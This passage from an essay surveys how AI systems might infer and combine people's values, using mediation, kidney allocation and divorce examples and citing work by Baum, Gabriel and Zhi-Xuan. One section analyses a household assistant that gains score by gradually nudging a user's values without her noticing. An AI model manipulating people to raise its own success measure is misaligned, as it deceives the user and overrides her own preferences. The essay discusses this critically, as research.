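A survey of a thousand people across many countries includes few from any one of them. In the PRISM study, the ranking of the ten best models depended heavily on which 100 people the researchers happened to sample. A company that wanted to know what people in Kenya or Japan thought would need many more participants from each country.

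### What happened after the consultations

Some organisations consult people in the hope of preventing conflict. Súdwest-Fryslân, the Dutch municipality that ran the energy consultation, had met public resistance to earlier sustainable energy projects and wanted to avoid more. It developed the policy options with 45 citizens before opening the consultation to everyone else. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* didn't test whether later projects met less resistance.

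Boston officials commissioned an algorithm to reduce racial disparities in school start times. According to Lee and colleagues, the plan overlooked things that mattered to the people affected, and the city dropped it after they objected. Understanding their values earlier might have prevented this. It might also have shown that families wanted incompatible schedules, in which case officials would still have faced the dispute, but before the software was written.

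The most successful case may be the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. The old rules took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years a transplant was likely to give them. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and urgent cases. Tessler and colleagues report that officials held several rounds of public consultation, then adopted a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. However, the process took 20 years, and medicine, the officials and many of the patients could have changed in that time. We can't tell how much of the approval came from the consultation rather than from better rules.

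A food charity could run a clearer test of whether involving stakeholders in design reduces conflict. When Lee and colleagues wrote, 412 Food Rescue was extending its model to organisations in four other cities. Some of these organisations could have involved stakeholders in designing the algorithm while others received the finished version. Comparing the numbers of complaints, refused deliveries and volunteers who quit would have shown more about conflict than asking participants whether they trusted an algorithm they had helped design. Four cities would be too few for a firm conclusion, but the records would be easy to keep.

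Many projects don't publish enough for outsiders to make even simple comparisons. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, finds that their documentation is uneven. It proposes a public atlas that grades the evidence for each project and lets communities dispute or correct what it says about them. The entries could also record who declined to take part and whether anyone later challenged the decision.

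## Whose values count and who decides

The people who eat the food that 412 Food Rescue delivers had no vote on its algorithm. The researchers had reasons for leaving them out, but had to make that choice before asking anyone a question, and better inference about donors and volunteers couldn't have corrected it.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the designers of any system meant to follow society's values have to decide who has standing (whose values the system takes into account), how to measure those values, and how to combine them. They can't leave these choices to the AI or to the people it consults, because even a vote on who may vote requires someone to decide first who votes in it. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

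### People outside the agreement

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. The occupants gain from a shorter journey, while everyone else gets more pollution and has no influence on the car. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming, which would be a large difference across all the world's cars.

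A mediator can make the same mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ben's friends will sit on the balcony so that the flat stays quiet. Each gets what matters most to them, and the mediator records a joint gain of 50 points. But the neighbour downstairs can no longer sleep, so conflict in the building may have risen even though every measure of conflict inside the flat has improved.

Some stakeholders are less able to complain than the neighbour. Children can't vote, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, though Baum thinks their exclusion may matter less if their parents have standing. Future generations have no one with as strong a reason as a parent to speak for them. Their influence would also depend on how researchers measured present people's concern for the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated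 discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how the studies measured the rates. Even at 5% a year, a harm a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of the same harm today.

A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from farmers may continue any cruel practices already in place. One that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or might conclude that it should set them free. But animals cannot state their preferences, so a person has to interpret what they want. Treating animals as stakeholders therefore gives extra influence to the people who interpret for them.

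Designers may also want to exclude some people, such as those who would teach a car to drive dangerously. Baum accepts there is a case for this, but someone has to define who is unfit, and past definitions of madness were very different from today's.

A survey alone would not settle such questions. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (a different Baum) distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which weighs moral considerations against one another. They argue that work on value alignment tends to use social aggregation to deal with moral uncertainty, often without making this explicit. If Ana, Ben and Clara voted that the neighbour's sleep didn't matter, the mediator would know their opinion but would have no better reason to ignore the neighbour.

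### Fair procedures

Gabriel addresses this kind of problem by looking for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. He considers three ways of finding them.

People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, which political philosophers call an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main candidate for such a consensus is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about what to do, while rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what those principles meant. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

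A second approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks they would choose safe AI and, more tentatively, rules that favour the worst-off. The balcony deal looks much worse from behind the veil, because you might be the neighbour. But somebody has to decide who you could turn out to be, and if the options include only present-day humans, the veil doesn't protect cows or future generations.

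The third approach is voting and public debate, which can make a decision legitimate because people have actually endorsed it. However, Arrow's theorem limits what any rule based on rankings can achieve, and someone must choose the voters and the voting rule. Gabriel concedes that this could lead to a regress, in which each procedure needs another to justify it.

Someone has to decide who gets to decide, so no starting point is neutral. Some are easier to correct than others, though. An all-male electorate was unjust, but women could campaign until it changed. The organisers of a consultation could publish a list of whom they left out and give those people a way to object. This would help neighbours and the clients of food pantries. It would not help livestock or future generations, who can never challenge the designers' first decision, so that decision matters most for them.

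### Preferences or norms

Once designers have settled who counts, they have to decide what to infer about those people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of weighing one value against another. Preferences also depend on context. A rater who says which of two answers follows an instruction better is judging them as answers, and a developer can learn little from that judgement about what would be good for the person who asked.

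Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the stakeholders would negotiate. A mediator's standards might require it to keep confidences and let both sides speak. Suppose Ben has privately told the mediator the least he would accept, and telling Ana would lead to a deal they both rated highly. A mediator that tried only to satisfy their preferences might tell her, but one bound by confidentiality would not.

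They accept preference learning in some cases. People shopping for groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score can represent what they want. Ana and Ben may be willing to make similar trade-offs about chores, but people who disagree about pork in a shared kitchen may not be.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for preferences in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it. By preferences he means everything a person cares about, so they would include a wish for a discreet mediator. On this view, norms are useful evidence of what people want, and a system doesn't need to target them separately.

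Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a model of someone's preferences can include their concern for norms and for other people. They reply that the system still lacks guidance when preferences change or conflict, and that some preferences are morally unacceptable. But the stakeholders who negotiate norms may leave others out, and the norms can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes training on preferences because it fixes what annotators said at one time, while the world keeps changing.

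Confidentiality and even-handedness limit how a mediator may behave, but a mediator that respects both could still fail to learn that quiet matters more to Ana than to Ben, and so miss the trade they could make.

### What people would have agreed to

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews models in which several people's objectives conflict and reports that no single objective can satisfy everyone. Contractualists respond by asking which arrangement each person could accept, instead of which has the highest total.

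Some decisions can't wait for a real negotiation. In 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues therefore proposed resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system approximates the agreement the parties would reach, and uses shortcuts when working it out in full would take too many resources.

Suppose the flatmates have banned guests on weeknights, and Ben's sister turns up at midnight after a fire in her building. Ana is on a flight, so nobody can ask her. The mediator could consider whether Ana would have accepted an exception for emergencies when the flatmates wrote the rule, given that she might need one herself. She probably would have. This seems a better reason for letting the sister in than calculating that Ben's relief outweighs Ana's annoyance, because the same test would protect Ana if Ben wanted an exception every week.

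The usual objection is that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. Ana may land to find that a machine has agreed to something on her behalf, based on a prediction that may be wrong in the same ways as any other inference about her. She should at least be able to reverse the decision once she is reachable.

The outcome also depends on the bargaining position the system assumes for each person. If it works out what the flatmates would agree to as things stand, whoever can most easily move out gets more, as Clara did under the Nash product. To work out what they would agree to as equals, it needs a definition of equality for that flat, which the flatmates may dispute.

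### Wishes that are hostile or too modest

Some preferences seem to be bad reasons to act, even when they are inferred accurately. Gabriel points out that people sometimes want others to suffer or to control other people's private lives. People can also want too little because they have adapted to poor circumstances.

Suppose Clara would gain 4 points from having a friend to stay for the weekend. Ana doesn't mind, but Ben resents Clara and would lose 5 points from seeing her happy. The total is −1, so a mediator following the utilitarian rule would advise against the visit. Without Ben's resentment, the total would be 4.

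The economist John Harsanyi held that malice and envy should not count when we add up people's utilities. The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". To do it, a mediator has to know why people want things, which is harder than knowing what they want. Once Ben learns how the filter works, he can give an acceptable reason, such as the bathroom getting crowded at weekends, and the same 5 points will still count.

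A less judgemental filter counts only what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well. This can correct mistakes. If Clara accepts the smallest room because she wrongly thinks she pays the lowest rent, showing her the figures may be enough. But the filter doesn't work for malice. Ben may already know exactly how unhappy Clara will be, and, as Gabriel notes, a person can be perfectly informed and still want to cause harm.

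When people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, information can correct a false belief about what they are entitled to, but it may not restore their willingness to ask for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. A system would have to look beyond the adapted preferences, which requires some view of how the person's life ought to go.

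Baum has a different worry about improved versions of people's values, which is that careful thought can lead to alarming conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded that having children is wrong, a view that would end humanity if everyone followed it. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't hold this view before he studied the question. This example shows that a designer can't simply assume reflection makes values better, though it doesn't show that reflection usually makes them worse.

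A mediator could instead limit the agreements it will propose. Gabriel favours building some objective constraints into AI systems, and notes that people disagree less about basic needs such as health and shelter than about which goals are rational. For example, a mediator might refuse to draft any agreement that leaves Clara's room without heating, whatever Ben wants and however little Clara asks for. It wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives, and nobody could get around the limit by giving a different reason. But such a limit can also block a deal that the person it is meant to protect has good reason to want.

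### When the system changes what it measures

So far the values have stayed the same while the system inferred them. Suppose a household assistant tries to maximise Ana's satisfaction, and she gets her way on guests and chores but not on quiet. She gives quiet a weight of 60, guests 10 and chores 30, so the arrangement is worth 40 points to her. Over several months the assistant encourages her to be more sociable, and her weights become 20, 50 and 30. The same arrangement is now worth 80 points to her.

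If the assistant judges its success by her new weights, it has a strong incentive to change her values. If it uses her old ones, it has no such incentive, but also no reason to help her discover that she enjoys company. Averaging her past and present values gives 60 points, so the assistant would still score higher by persuading her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that avoiding unwanted influence requires a way to tell legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones. They cite 2024 work by Carroll and colleagues that found no obvious way to do this.

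A ban on influence would rule out mediation. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. One described parties who arrive fixed in their positions and begin to change if the mediation is working well. A system that held people to their first answers would hinder that change. Whether influence is acceptable may depend partly on how the change happens. Ana could reasonably welcome a change that came from hearing Ben out, and resent one that came from months of nudges she hadn't noticed.

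The incentive to influence people can also come from outside the system. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that if AI systems follow society's combined values, people can bias the systems by manipulating those values. According to a summary by GCRI, the institute where he works, they could also try to change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or genocide. A less extreme example would be a company that floods a consultation with supporters. Baum proposes combining ethical judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable with rules to enforce them.

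### Consent and privacy

Liscio and colleagues argue that value inference is legitimate only if stakeholders consent to it and have a way to dispute the results. Consent is fairly simple when one person uses an assistant alone, but in a dispute, Ana may agree and Ben may refuse. The mediator can still infer a good deal about Ben from Ana's account and his messages to her. If it ignores this information, it will account for only Ana's priorities and may propose trades that suit nobody. Some people also can't refuse freely, such as an employee whose manager suggested the mediator.

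Inferred values are often sensitive. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection can cover information that reveals such facts only indirectly. A company whose AI mediator inferred that a flatmate avoided pork for religious reasons would therefore probably need her explicit consent or another legal exception.

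The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. It also classifies certain AI systems for alternative dispute resolution, including mediation, as high-risk. These rules restrict how a company may collect and use what it infers, but they don't determine whose values should come first when the parties want different things.

### Who chooses the rule

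Garcia Ayala and colleagues call the problem of deciding whose values to put first the prioritization challenge. A mediation agent may have to choose among the values of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the session and the client who pays. Whichever it puts first, its behaviour will fail to match someone else's values.

In one case from the researchers' interviews, a lead mediator and his junior colleague were working with two groups of students who often fought. The colleague shared a background with one group, joked with them in Spanish slang and began to tell them off. The other group withdrew. The lead mediator thought his colleague was no longer neutral, while the researchers suggest that the slang was necessary to build rapport. An agent told to flag departures from the plan would have sided with the lead mediator, even though no one had decided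 that it should.

Financial incentives can determine whose values count just as quietly. The researchers point out that a company paid for each agreement may build an agent that closes cases quickly, which favours whoever can decide fastest. If a company instead relies on mediators' satisfaction scores, its agent may learn to agree with mediators. Either company could bias its agent against the parties without intending to.

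One answer is to give users control, which works well for decisions they can make separately, such as how to rank posts in their own feeds. But the three flatmates need one house agreement. If each could choose the rule, Ana and Ben would choose the utilitarian one, which leads to agreement X, and Clara would choose the egalitarian one, which leads to Y.

Ana, Ben and Clara could vote on the rule, but Ana and Ben would win and Clara would be left with 1 point, just as if they had voted on the agreements themselves. A vote on the rule adds protection for the minority only if people don't yet know whom each rule will favour, or if the minority can block the result. Public votes on rules for AI systems have the same problem, because a group that usually loses under averaging may also lose the vote on whether to average.

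Zaghouani suggests agreeing on the rule in advance. Representatives of the participants and facilitators would sign a "deliberation constitution" that limited how much weight the system could give to overall approval, coverage of different views and criticisms from minorities. Each participant would normally have three chances per round to challenge how the text represented them, plus up to two more, with members of smaller groups getting more. Someone from a group making up 10% of participants would get 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8. People could also veto the final text. The scheme is untested, and a veto gives most power to whoever does best if nothing changes.

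A system could also avoid combining people's values. Several mediators told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that only the parties can make the decision. A system that followed this principle would explain each side's concerns and leave the decision to them. This respects the parties' authority, but the outcome depends on who bargains better and who can wait longer.

Even an AI's suggestions can take some of the decision away from the parties. One mediator described a case in which an AI proposed a settlement figure and the negotiation stalled around that figure. *AI and Community Mediation* (Stephens, 2025) summarises the views of six experienced community mediators. One of them wondered whether choosing from a machine's list of options would reduce people's self-determination, but also thought such a list could help with complicated divisions of property.

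### A divorce between unequal parties

Garcia Ayala and colleagues also interviewed a divorce mediator who sometimes accepts cases with signs of domestic violence if the victim clearly wants to go ahead. A client may say she would rather give up things she could win in court than stay married through a long and hostile process.

Suppose a couple are dividing property worth 100 points, and a court would give each of them half. The husband would lose 10 points in money and trouble by going to court. The wife would lose 40, because she is afraid of him and going to court would keep her married to him for longer. Without a settlement, he can expect 40 and she can expect 10. Any settlement that divides all the property between them avoids their combined loss of 50.

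The Nash product divides that 50 equally, so he gets 65 points and she gets 35. If he frightens her more, so that she would now lose 50 points by going to court, the split becomes 70 to 30. He gains 5 points by threatening her, even though the mediator has inferred both sides' values correctly. The utilitarian rule can't choose between these splits, because every full division of the property totals 100 points. The egalitarian rule would give each of them 50.

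Filtering mistakes out of her preferences wouldn't change much either, because she knows what she is giving up and has a good reason for it. A contractualist who imagined the couple bargaining as equals would ignore the extra burden of her fear and arrive at 50 each. Both would be better off with this split than in court, but the husband may refuse it if he knows that she would accept 35.

A mediator could make a fair split one of its norms and refuse to draft anything else. If the husband refused the fair split, his wife would have to go to court, where she could expect 10 points instead of 35. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a similar danger with an imagined screening agent that stops a mediation when it detects signs of violence. Stopping the mediation might close off the victim's only quick way out.

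Human mediators disagree about how hard to push people towards an agreement. One recalled a husband who wanted his wife out on the street, and said he had worked on the man until they reached a fair agreement. Another thought that such pressure overstepped her role.

With these numbers, a mediator should at least propose the even split and not reveal how little the wife would accept. It could tell her privately what a court would probably award, and draft a deal that is worse for her only if she still wanted it. She would then make the final decision, and her fear would not be treated as a reason to offer her less. A mediator that did this would not be strictly neutral, because it would use what it had learned about her to protect her rather than to reach the quickest deal. The husband could object, but he would lose only an advantage he gained by frightening her.

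This assumes that the mediator notices the fear. One mediator interviewed ran a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, then got a message from the husband saying that his wife was verbally abusive. The mediator said she wouldn't have known otherwise. Software may do no better, since an abuser can sound calm and cooperative while a victim sounds confused or hostile. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite evidence that existing screening tools for partner violence can detect as few as 30% of cases. They suggest that an agent might instead search a session for evidence of coercion when the mediator asks, and leave the judgement to the mediator. Nobody has yet tested this with real couples.
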